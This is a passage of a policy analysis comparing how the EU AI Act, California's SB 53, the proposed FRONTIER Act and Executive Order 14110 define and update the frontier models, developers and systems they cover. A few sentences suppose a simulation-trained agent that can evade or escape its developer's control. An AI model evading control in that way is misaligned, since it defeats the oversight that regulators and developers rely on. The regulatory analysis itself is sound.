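Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the premise that technical properties are a poor guide to which models need attention. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Legislators could write a rule for each such case, but they would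 have to keep adding rules.

The next premise is that many risks come from the company as a whole. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff or quietly abolish an internal safety check. Two of its models might also be dangerous only together, for instance if one was a capable agent with no information about making pathogens and the other was a weaker model that could supply it. These risks are a good reason to give companies duties that extend beyond a single model, but a weaker reason to define coverage by company, because a statute could use a model to decide who is covered and then regulate the whole firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that approach as a sensible intermediate step.

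They also argue that companies change more slowly than models and are easier for officials without technical training to follow. American law regulates banks and insurers largely as firms because their products change quickly, but it approves drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. AI companies also change quickly, though the comparison with banks is reasonable. Ineffable Intelligence, for example, raised its $1.1 billion about five months after it was incorporated.

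The most vulnerable premise behind a high spending threshold is that only a few rich companies can build frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If that is right, the threshold covers all of them and spares start-ups. But Caputo warned that the premise may stop being true if developers find alternatives to scaling up pretraining.

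The sample text also depends partly on architecture, because it counts only spending on models trained on "extensive, diverse datasets of natural language or other modalities". The developer of a simulation-trained agent could argue, as it could under SB 53, that a simulator is not a dataset. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an illustration, and legislators could easily remove the phrase. The FRONTIER Act's definition of AI spending does not mention data.

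### Spin-offs and cheap research

A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Banking law, for example, treats firms under common control as one. A sham split would also be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

A draft statute by Ball treats 25 percent of the voting interests as control. The FRONTIER Act adds together the revenue and spending of affiliates but does not define control. It describes an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, might exclude a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A judge would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the provision's purpose.

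No rule about affiliates would cover an independent spin-off. If ten researchers leave a large laboratory to start a company, they take much of their knowledge with them, but the laboratory's spending does not count towards the new company's total. If they have found a cheap way to train powerful models, the company may never reach the threshold. A university group might also publish such a method for anyone to use.

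Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the largest developers, entity-based regulation will still be necessary but will not be enough, and they concede that they have no very good answer for the risks it would miss. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They argue that the special problems of foundation models come from the models themselves, and that the developers vary considerably.

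### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act combines a model definition with tests of company size. The bottom tier includes every frontier developer. These companies must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it.

A large frontier developer is one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and hire an independent auditor every year. A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. It must also hire a licensed organisation to continuously assess whether its safety measures are adequate and to report at least every six months.

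Under the first draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a company was a frontier developer only if it had trained or begun training a frontier model and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. A large frontier developer needed more than $500 million. Because the draft did not take spending into account, a company with billions from investors but no revenue could have trained the most powerful model in the world without being a frontier developer.

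The investment firm a16z, which backs start-ups that would benefit from revenue thresholds, defends them in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*. It argues that training cost is hard to calculate because several companies may share the cost of training one model. Revenue is easier to check, but it measures sales, and several well-funded AI laboratories have chosen to do research for years before selling anything.

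The following imaginary companies show what changed between June and July. All figures cover three years and are spread evenly over them.

| Company | Revenue | AI spending | Trained a frontier model? | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | $3 billion | Yes | Not covered | Bottom tier |
| B | $90 million | $2 billion | Yes | Not covered | Large |
| C | $2.4 billion | $600 million | Yes | Large | Bottom tier |
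| D | $30 billion | $25 billion | Yes | Large | Very large |
| E | $30 billion | $25 billion | No | Not covered | Not covered |

The July bill only partly closes the loophole. Company A now has to publish reports and disclose incidents, but the higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so it would need no safety framework or auditor even if it spent $20 billion. Replacing "both" with "either" would fix this, though it would also place companies with large revenues and little AI spending in the higher tiers.

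The model definition still determines which companies are covered, and the tiers only sort those companies. Company E is as large as company D, but if its most powerful AI was not "trained on a broad data set", it has no frontier model and is not a frontier developer of any size.

The model definition also limits what a covered company has to do. In the text that the U.S. House of Representatives received, the safety framework applies to "each frontier model", and so do the duties to publish reports and disclose incidents. Company D would not have to publish a report on a frugal learner it released, because the model's training compute is below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer instead disclose major new capabilities in any model or system it is training, storing or deploying.

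Another proposal, described in Lawfare, would regulate companies through a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules bind its members by law, as in American finance. The rules would apply to "all frontier AI developers", so this proposal would also need a definition of who those developers are.

### The simulation-trained agent and the frugal learner

At the chip speed and $2 hourly price used earlier, the simulation-trained agent costs about $280 million to train, compared with $1.4 million for the frugal learner.

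| Definition | Simulation-trained agent | Frugal learner |
|---|---|---|
| Risk alone | Yes, if evaluators find that it is dangerous | Yes, if the best models of the day are dangerous |
| Novelty | Yes | Yes if the test concerns the method, perhaps not if it concerns abilities |
| Developer spending above $1 billion a year | Depends on the company's other spending | Only if a large company built it |
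| FRONTIER Act | Doubtful | No |

A novelty test covers the agent most clearly, since no regulator has experience with such a powerful general agent. A risk test is less certain to cover it, because the case would probably rest on the agent's ability to evade control, which is difficult to test safely. A spending threshold might cover it only briefly, because a company with Ineffable's $1.1 billion and no other money could spend more than $1 billion in one year but not again the next.

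Spending is the worst test for the frugal learner, because a company would need to pay for more than 700 such training runs in a year to reach $1 billion. But Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would cover the model if Google or OpenAI built it, without anyone having to count FLOP.

The novelty test could miss the frugal learner because regulators may already know what a model of that ability can do. The low cost of building one would be new, and would allow thousands of organisations to do so. A risk definition can account for this because the number of people with access is part of the risk.

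## Letting regulators update the definitions

Every definition tested so far misses some kind of AI, and a legislature can't know in advance which kind developers will build. It could write the best definition it can and let a regulator correct it later. Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and expect a law without it to soon stop covering its intended targets. Existing powers to update definitions differ widely, but most apply only to numbers. Regulators can therefore correct a badly set threshold, but the legislature usually has to step in when a definition uses the wrong category.

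| Measure | Who acts | What can change | Direction | Timing | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The 10^25 threshold, benchmarks and indicators, and the Annex XIII criteria | Up or down | At any time, with an objection period of three to six months | Parliament or Council can object |
| California: SB 53 | Department of Technology recommends, Legislature decides | "Frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" | Up or down | Report by January 1, 2027, then every year | A new statute is necessary |
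| FRONTIER Act, July text | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds | Up only | Review at least every two years, 180 days' delay | Public comment and courts |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Department of Commerce | Any technical condition for the reporting duties | Any | As needed, on a regular basis | Public comment, courts and the President |

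### Delegated acts in the EU

The European Commission can amend parts of the AI Act through delegated acts, which are regulations that the legislature has empowered it to adopt. Article 51(3) lets it change the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes, the Commission can also supplement the benchmarks and indicators, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. Article 52(4) lets it update the criteria in Annex XIII, which it uses to designate individual models.

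Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states before adopting a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can revoke the power at any time.

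None of this applies to Article 3(63), the definition of a general-purpose AI model. The EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and this definition sets the scope of a whole chapter of duties, which would be hard to call non-essential. Parliament and the Council would have to amend it themselves. Article 112, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report on the whole Act by August 2, 2029 and every four years after that, and to propose amendments if necessary.

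The Commission can propose an amendment without waiting for a review. It proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the legislature adopted it about eight months later. Legislators hurried because the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. A change to Article 3(63) with no such deadline could take much longer.

As of December 2026, no published delegated act appears to have changed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission could change the lower figure of 10^23 FLOP without a delegated act, because that figure is only in its guidelines.

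### California's yearly review

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year "whether and how to update" three definitions, which do not include "foundation model" (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.14). The recommendations should keep "frontier model" applying to foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers.

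The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law applies, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. It must also consider thresholds used elsewhere and align with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the department would have a reason to recommend against a definition broader than the federal one.

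The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, through a form with a field for each of the three terms. The department's first report is due on January 1, 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an online schedule, lists due dates up to 2039 but no filed report yet.

An earlier draft of SB 53, as it stood in July 2025, would have let the state Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from January 2027, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). That draft's duties applied to large developers, so the power would have determined which companies had to comply.

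Under the draft, the Attorney General could not have used this power to add poorer companies, or companies well behind the frontier, to the definition. That would have required a new statute. If the Attorney General concluded that such companies could create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have sent the Legislature a report with a proposal.

By September the sponsors had removed the Attorney General's power, one of several changes that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed to "opposition concerns". The Legislature now gets advice every year but doesn't have to act on it.

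### The raise-only rule in the FRONTIER Act

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, in the text the U.S. House of Representatives received in July, would allow the regulator to increase, but not decrease, the compute threshold and the revenue and spending thresholds for larger developers. At least every two years, the regulator would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish its reasons. A new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule and would apply only to later obligations. Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the bill's rulemaking authority "narrow".

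Each increase would release models or companies from duties. If the regulator raised the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 and later regretted it, it could probably repeal its own rule and restore the original threshold, but it could never go lower than that.

The bill's criteria fit this restriction badly. The regulator is supposed to choose the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. At the rate of improvement assumed earlier, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations at the time of one review would take only about 1.6 × 10^25 operations by the next.

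Raising the threshold makes more sense if the law is meant to stay focused on the leading companies, since Epoch AI expects many more models to pass 10^26 by 2030. That would fit California's goal of covering developers "at the frontier", but California's department can recommend changes in either direction. The FRONTIER Act has a fixed standard of danger, but it only lets the regulator raise the threshold, which suits a standard defined relative to the leading companies.

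It is unclear whether the rule will survive. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, wanted to add provisions on containing models. The full text of Trahan's November revision doesn't appear to be available yet, so the July wording is still the best evidence of what the sponsors intend.

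### The open mandate in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order required the Department of Commerce to define "the set of technical conditions" that would trigger the order's reporting duties, and to update them as needed. The department could have raised or lowered the compute threshold, replaced it with a capability test, or added a condition unforeseen in 2023. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change only the compute thresholds.

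In practice, the department took more than ten months to propose keeping the same threshold. Its power was broad, but it rested on an executive order that a new president could cancel alone, and President Trump did so before the rule was final.

### Bringing in the frugal learner

Suppose a small company releases the frugal learner in April 2027, and within days its test scores show that it matches the best models on the market. The company used only 10^24 FLOP. Suppose also that the FRONTIER Act has become law in its July form and, for comparison, that Executive Order 14110 is still in force.

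**European Union.** The Commission could designate the model as having systemic risk without changing any rule, probably within months. The company could ask for a reassessment six months later at the earliest. The Commission could also lower the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act. If it adopted the act in July 2027, the new threshold would take effect in October, or in January 2028 if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. A benchmark indicator, which Article 51(3) seems to allow, would cover fewer of the weaker models than a threshold below 10^24.

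**California.** The department's January 2027 report would come too early to mention the model. If legislators waited for the January 2028 report and passed a bill that year, it would normally take effect on January 1, 2029. They could save a year by acting on their own initiative in 2027. An urgency statute, which needs a two-thirds vote, could apply immediately. Even then, the company would owe only the lighter duties unless it also met SB 53's revenue test. The 2025 draft would not have helped much either, because the company's lack of money would probably have put it outside the Attorney General's power.

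**FRONTIER Act.** The regulator could never cover the model. Every two years, it would review whether the threshold should go up. It would be free to tell Congress that the threshold was too high, but the bill doesn't require that, and only Congress could lower it.

Under Executive Order 14110, Commerce could have added a capability condition. At the pace of its first attempt, it would have proposed one in early 2028 and finished later that year at the earliest.

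The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed schedule for reviewing its thresholds, but it is the only one of the four under which the regulator could not do anything about this model. The power to make changes therefore matters more here than the official review schedule.

### When changing a number does not help

The simulation-trained agent is already above every compute threshold. What keeps it out of American law, if anything does, is the data set condition.

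The Commission could cover the agent most easily, either by treating it as an exception under its guidelines or by revising them. But if the Court of Justice read Article 3(63) narrowly, no delegated act could fix the problem.

In California, a recommendation to change the threshold would not bring the agent under the statute. Because its reports are not binding, the department could also point out that the definition of a foundation model no longer works, though the statute doesn't ask it to. The 2025 draft was similarly limited, since the Attorney General could have changed who counted as a large developer but not the definition of a foundation model, which the duties concerned.

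The FRONTIER Act gives its regulator no power to update the definition of "foundation model". The regulator could publish its view that a simulator counts as a data set, but a company could challenge that view in court. Under the executive order, Commerce would not have needed to act, because the interim conditions already covered the agent.

### Making a federal rule in the United States

A broader power in the FRONTIER Act would still be subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make rules. The usual procedure, known as notice and comment, has several steps:

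1. The agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments from the public.
2. It reads the comments and answers the significant ones.
3. It publishes the final rule with its reasons.
4. The rule takes effect, usually at least 30 to 60 days later.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. For economically significant rules, review by a White House office called OIRA typically adds several months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", such as when delay would harm the public interest. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline by statute.

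The procedure also has advantages. Commenters can point out that a proposed threshold would cover university projects nobody meant to regulate, and companies get time to prepare. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay favours preparation over speed. The delay does little harm when a rule only removes duties, but it would be a more serious problem if the regulator could add duties and a newly discovered model was already dangerous.

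### What courts allow Congress to delegate

Until 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice, called *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means and follow an agency's reading only as far as it persuades them. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that courts would now dominate regulatory questions, including which rules will "constrain the development of A.I."

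*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says the dissent somewhat overstates the effect on AI, and illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one with an output between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than one horsepower was not small. The department won because the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today the court would choose whichever reading it thought was better.

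A rule declaring that a simulator is "a broad data set" would raise the same kind of dispute. The FRONTIER Act explicitly lets its regulator raise thresholds and set criteria for modifications, so a company could argue that Congress deliberately withheld the power to redefine "foundation model". Congress can avoid this dispute by expressly authorising an agency to define a term, which *Loper Bright* still permits. The authorisation has to cover the kind of change the agency needs to make, because permission to update a compute threshold might not allow it to switch to a measure other than compute.

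Very broad permission to update definitions is open to challenge under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the hypothetical example of a licensing law that lets Commerce set and update "technical conditions" for frontier models. Ten years later, developers invent a kind of AI that reaches the frontier with little compute, and Commerce adds a capability test to cover it. A sceptical court could hold that Congress had not clearly authorised such an expansion. The frugal learner is almost exactly this case, so the open mandate that looked most useful for covering it would also be the most vulnerable to this challenge.

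In February 2026, the Court applied similar reasoning to presidential power in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, holding by six votes to three that a 1977 emergency powers law does not authorise the President to impose tariffs. Three justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. General wording is therefore a risky basis for a large new power, even before judges who dislike the doctrine.

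The nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away its power to legislate, is a further limit. Under the current test, a statute need only give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935. Some justices want a stricter test, but in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Court kept the existing one and upheld a programme that subsidises telephone and internet service, again by six votes to three.

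For a frontier AI law, these decisions favour giving the regulator an explicit, limited power to update the definition. Congress could expressly authorise the regulator to change the training-data condition, the output condition and the compute threshold, and to add capability tests, in order to cover the most advanced models that could contribute to a catastrophe. A court would then have both an authorisation for the changes and a principle to judge them by. This would be legally safer than telling the regulator to update the definition "as needed", and far more useful than only permitting it to raise three numbers.

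### How much discretion to give

The arguments for giving regulators broad powers are speed, which the MTOPS episode illustrates, and expertise. An agency can employ people to follow AI research full time, but few legislators can do so themselves.

Expertise depends on which agency gets the job, though. California's Department of Technology normally approves and oversees the state government's own computer projects, which doesn't require knowledge of reinforcement learning. Arnold and Bernardo list weak agency capacity as one of three main barriers to updating definitions well, and recommend assigning the task to a competent body with enough money, data and access to experts.

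The other barriers they discuss are uncertainty for companies and overreach by officials. A developer planning an autumn training run doesn't want the definition to change that summer, so regular review dates and fixed notice periods would help. To limit overreach, Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause, which might confine updates to models that are the most advanced so far in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk. Because such a clause wouldn't depend on how a model was trained, it could limit the regulator without excluding either the frugal learner or the simulation-trained agent.

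Purpose clauses don't fully answer the objection about accountability, because someone still has to decide what counts as "most advanced", and voters can't remove that official directly. The EU reduces the problem by letting either Parliament or the Council block a delegated act. Congress could not copy this, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single chamber cannot overturn an agency's decision. Under a 1996 law, the two chambers can reject a new rule together, but the President can veto their resolution and would usually support a rule from the President's own administration.

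The regulator may also come to depend on the companies it regulates, which economists call capture. Frontier developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and they have the strongest reasons to comment on a proposed threshold. Regulators and developers also recruit from overlapping groups of experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, had thirteen writers. One has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. A member of the report's advisory group has since joined OpenAI. These moves aren't evidence of capture, but a regulator that refused to hire or consult such people would have trouble finding experts.

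Broad powers can also weaken a law. An administration that opposed frontier AI regulation could use a power to raise or lower the threshold to set it at 10^30, leaving almost nobody covered. This is a strong argument against unlimited discretion, but it does not support the raise-only rule, which allows the same increase. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the regulator, so the President's allies would control the decision. The bill's criteria would give judges a basis for striking down an extreme increase, but only if somebody sued. Companies freed from their duties would not sue, and members of the public might be unable to show the personal injury that federal courts require.

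Supporters of the raise-only rule could reply that imposing new burdens is a job for elected legislators, and that start-ups need to know that officials won't suddenly lower the threshold to include them. Congress could meet these reasonable concerns with limits in both directions, for example by allowing any compute threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 and requiring a new statute to go outside that range. The frugal learner, at 10^24, would still fall below any threshold in that range, so the regulator would also need the power to designate individual models, as the Commission can.

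### California's next bill

California may soon revise its statute. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November 18 press release from the Governor of California, announced recommendations that Newsom had ordered in September. They would let the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and allow officials to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

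None of the four measures at the top of the press release would change SB 53's definitions. The standards are meant to apply to "all AI companies", which taken literally would include a two-person start-up, but the release also describes the oversight as being for "powerful AI models". A bill will have to specify which companies are covered. If it tied the shutdown power to SB 53's existing term "frontier model", officials might be unable to stop a simulation-trained agent that had escaped its developer's control, for the same reason that the federal emergency power might not cover it.

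The Carnegie report by Ziosi et al. treats which companies to cover as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due the month Becerra takes office, so legislators could consider the definitions and the new powers together. They could also add "foundation model" to the terms the department reviews every year. That would not by itself bring any new model under the law, but the department would have to check each January whether the most advanced AI is still trained on a broad data set.

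## Whether the law should cover the model or the system

Even a regulator that could change every threshold would have to apply it to some regulated unit, which in most of the laws described so far is a model. People use models through chatbots, coding tools and robots, which combine a model with a lot of other software. Much of what these products can do depends on that software. A frontier AI law could attach its duties to the whole system rather than the model alone.

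### Where a model ends

Governments and engineers use "model" and "system" loosely. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and searched more than 80 official and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a similar term but only 43 of an AI model. Most official definitions derive from work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's surroundings, such as a robot's map of a room. By 2024 it described a model as the core component that a system uses to turn inputs into outputs, with parameters that "usually remain fixed after deployment".

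Sun and colleagues took three tests from the 2024 description: whether the system needs a part to produce its outputs, whether training changes the part's parameters, and whether those parameters usually stay fixed after release. They applied the tests to each part of a system built on a language model, then simplified them. They propose that a model is the "trained parameters and their architecture", where architecture means the exact calculations that turn an input into an output. A system is one or more models, an interface that receives inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects everything. For a coding tool, this gives the following results:

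| Part of the tool | Part of the model? |
|---|---|
| Weights of the neural network | Yes |
| Adapter (a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning) | Yes |
| System prompt (the company's standing instructions) | No |
| Documents that the tool looks up | No |
| Setting for how random the answers are | No |
| Safety filter | Possibly, if it is itself a trained network |

Sun and colleagues say that a trained filter may be part of the model, but later treat filters as part of the system. A filter that works on its own is probably best described as a second model in the same system.

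Sun and colleagues intend the proposal for today's neural networks and expect it to remain useful for at least five to ten years. For other kinds of AI, they define a model more loosely as the "reasoning or knowledge core" of a system, and they accept that some systems may have no distinct part that fits this definition.

### One set of weights in three products

Suppose a company trains one set of weights and uses them in three ways. As a bare model, with only the software needed to run it, they correctly repair a software fault in 20 percent of attempts. In a chatbot, a system prompt makes the model ask for missing details, which raises the rate to 25 percent. The chatbot also has a filter that blocks requests for malicious code.

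The company then builds a coding tool that searches technical manuals, which raises the success rate to 35 percent per attempt. The tool also tests each repair and makes up to eight attempts. If the attempts are independent and the tests detect a correct repair, the chance of success is 1 − 0.65^8, or about 97 percent.

All three products use the same weights, so under the definition proposed by Sun and colleagues they contain the same model, and its training compute is unchanged. But according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, many improvements of this kind raise performance as much as a fivefold or greater increase in training compute would. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would perform as well inside the tool as a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would on its own. The training compute counted under American law would still be 4 × 10^25 FLOP,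 which is below the legal threshold.

Changes to a system can also make a model's behaviour worse. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and argued that the app's ability to write sexual content came from that model. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked at how the developers had changed the system prompt, configured the safety settings and designed the app. The developers have appealed.

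### How the EU divides the duties

The EU AI Act regulates models and systems separately. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that legislators did not change either definition in July.

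In the EU, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, and providers of the most advanced models also have to test them and reduce their risks. A company that builds a system with a model is a "downstream provider", even if it made the model itself, and its duties depend mostly on what the system is for. Software that screens job applicants, for example, is high-risk and has to meet detailed requirements. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 12 or 16 months, to December 2027 at the earliest, so the EU has little experience yet with many of its rules for systems.

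Some newer rules for systems already apply. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not sell a system whose purpose is to generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system that foreseeably produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards. Two companies could therefore use the same image model, and only the one without a reliable filter would break the law.

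The division also affects who supervises a system. The AI Office is solely responsible for supervising most systems built on a provider's own model, including models made within the same corporate group, according to RGPD's *Article 75*, a copy of the amended provision. Two identical chatbots can therefore have different supervisors if one company trained its own model and the other licensed it.

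In practice, the duties for models and systems overlap. Sun and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for providers of the most advanced models lists filters and staged access among the ways to reduce a model's risks. These are parts of a system under their definition, but the model's provider is often best placed to add them.

### The missing definition in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act that the U.S. House of Representatives received gives "artificial intelligence model" the meaning it has in a 2020 federal law, but that law doesn't define the term. Its definitions in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2022) include "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", but no kind of model.

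The word "model" appears in the bill's definition of artificial intelligence, which describes systems that perceive their surroundings and "abstract such perceptions into models". This closely follows the OECD's 2019 wording, in which a model was a system's representation of its environment, but the bill's drafters obviously didn't mean the word in that sense.

A court could more sensibly interpret "artificial intelligence model" in one of two ways. Because the bill lists "AI", "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model" together, a judge could give all three the meaning of artificial intelligence. A model would then be a "machine-based system", and the whole coding tool might count as one. Or a judge could treat the term as undefined and adopt the engineers' meaning, which would probably be something like trained parameters and their architecture. The bill's definition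 of "deploy" favours the engineers' meaning, since it refers to making a model available for "combination with other software". That phrase would be odd if the model already included the software around it. Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence to the definitions.

Even on the narrower reading, the bill partly accounts for systems. For example, adding web search to a frontier model may be a "substantial modification" that requires a new disclosure. But the bill does not cover the model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, however good the coding tool built on it becomes.

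The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". If an automated hacking program used a frontier model only to translate its ransom notes, while other software found the security flaws and broke in, the model's contribution would probably be immaterial. But if the model chose which flaw to exploit, the exclusion would not apply, even though other software delivered the attack.

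The bill doesn't define "materially". The exclusion adds less than it seems to, because a catastrophic risk must already be one to which the developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute". The exclusion is written in the past tense, which suits an investigation after an incident better than a forecast before release. It does not take a model out of the law, but a company could rely on it when deciding whether an attack was reportable, because developers have to report harm that results from a catastrophic risk.

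### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

Few governments have decided more clearly whether the law should cover the model or the system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, which excludes the United States and China. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched official texts using the same set of terms and applied an eight-step relevance test to each candidate document. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction. The researchers kept 101 documents, ranging from statutes to national strategies, and found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a subclass such as generative AI.

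About half of the definitions describe a model, and only four describe a system in the EU's sense. Another eight use the word "system" but list properties of a model. Of the rest, eight refer only to "AI" or "technology", five mention models and systems together, and two are about services. Among the twenty, only the EU has binding law that separates models from systems.

Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately and warn against generalising from them. Much of the vagueness is also in unenforceable guidance and strategies, since only five of the 20 binding documents define general-purpose AI. The other 15 impose duties without defining the AI they cover, so it can be unclear whether a rule binds the company that trained a model or the company that built a product with it.

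### Arguments for each unit

A regulator can keep track of a few dozen advanced models, but not of every product that customers build on them. Schwab and colleagues argue that a model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training, and that those capabilities are then present in every system that uses it. Whether a model can generate sexual images of children, for instance, depends on its training data and safety tuning. A company that rents access to the model can add a filter, but usually cannot inspect the data or retrain the weights. Testing the model once also spares thousands of customers from repeating the same expensive tests.

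Rules for systems can leave a troublesome model in circulation. Under a settlement in the United States, Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had to restrict access to its database of faces but could still sell the algorithm. The problem would be worse with a downloadable frontier model, because the developer can't hold it back after release and nobody controls all the systems people build with it.

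But a test before release can miss much of what a model will later be able to do. In the earlier example, an evaluator who tested only the bare model would find a 20 percent success rate, while a customer's tool could reach 97 percent. Evaluators can narrow this gap by giving the model search, code execution and many attempts, but they cannot test it with tools that do not exist yet. How well model rules work therefore depends on how much of a model's eventual ability evaluators can bring out in advance.

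Rules for systems apply where people encounter a capability and the harm it can cause. They also suit countries that cannot easily influence training. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht, who argues that such countries should concentrate on how companies deploy AI. The EU's definition of an AI system does not mention data or compute, so it covers both chatbots and agents trained in simulation. But it also covers software that scores loan applications, so a frontier law built on it would still need a capability or risk test to identify the systems it is meant to regulate.

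Timing is a more serious objection. In the twenty jurisdictions, prohibitions on what people do with AI outnumber prohibitions on what it can do by nearly four to one, and Schwab and colleagues conclude that enforcement "waits on harm". Waiting may be tolerable for fake images, but not for an engineered pathogen. For catastrophic risks, it is probably better to keep pre-release testing and protection of the weights as duties of the model's developer, and to add system-level duties for safeguards and incident reports. The EU does roughly this, but the arrangement depends on somebody having made a general model.

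### The team of specialists

Under Sun and colleagues' proposed definition, the team's 40 narrow models would still count as 40 models. The definition treats several trained parts as one model only when they work together on a single output and cannot be used separately. Many language models use such a design, called mixture of experts, in which a network sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. A developer could therefore get a different legal result by training 40 experts inside one network, even if customers noticed no difference.

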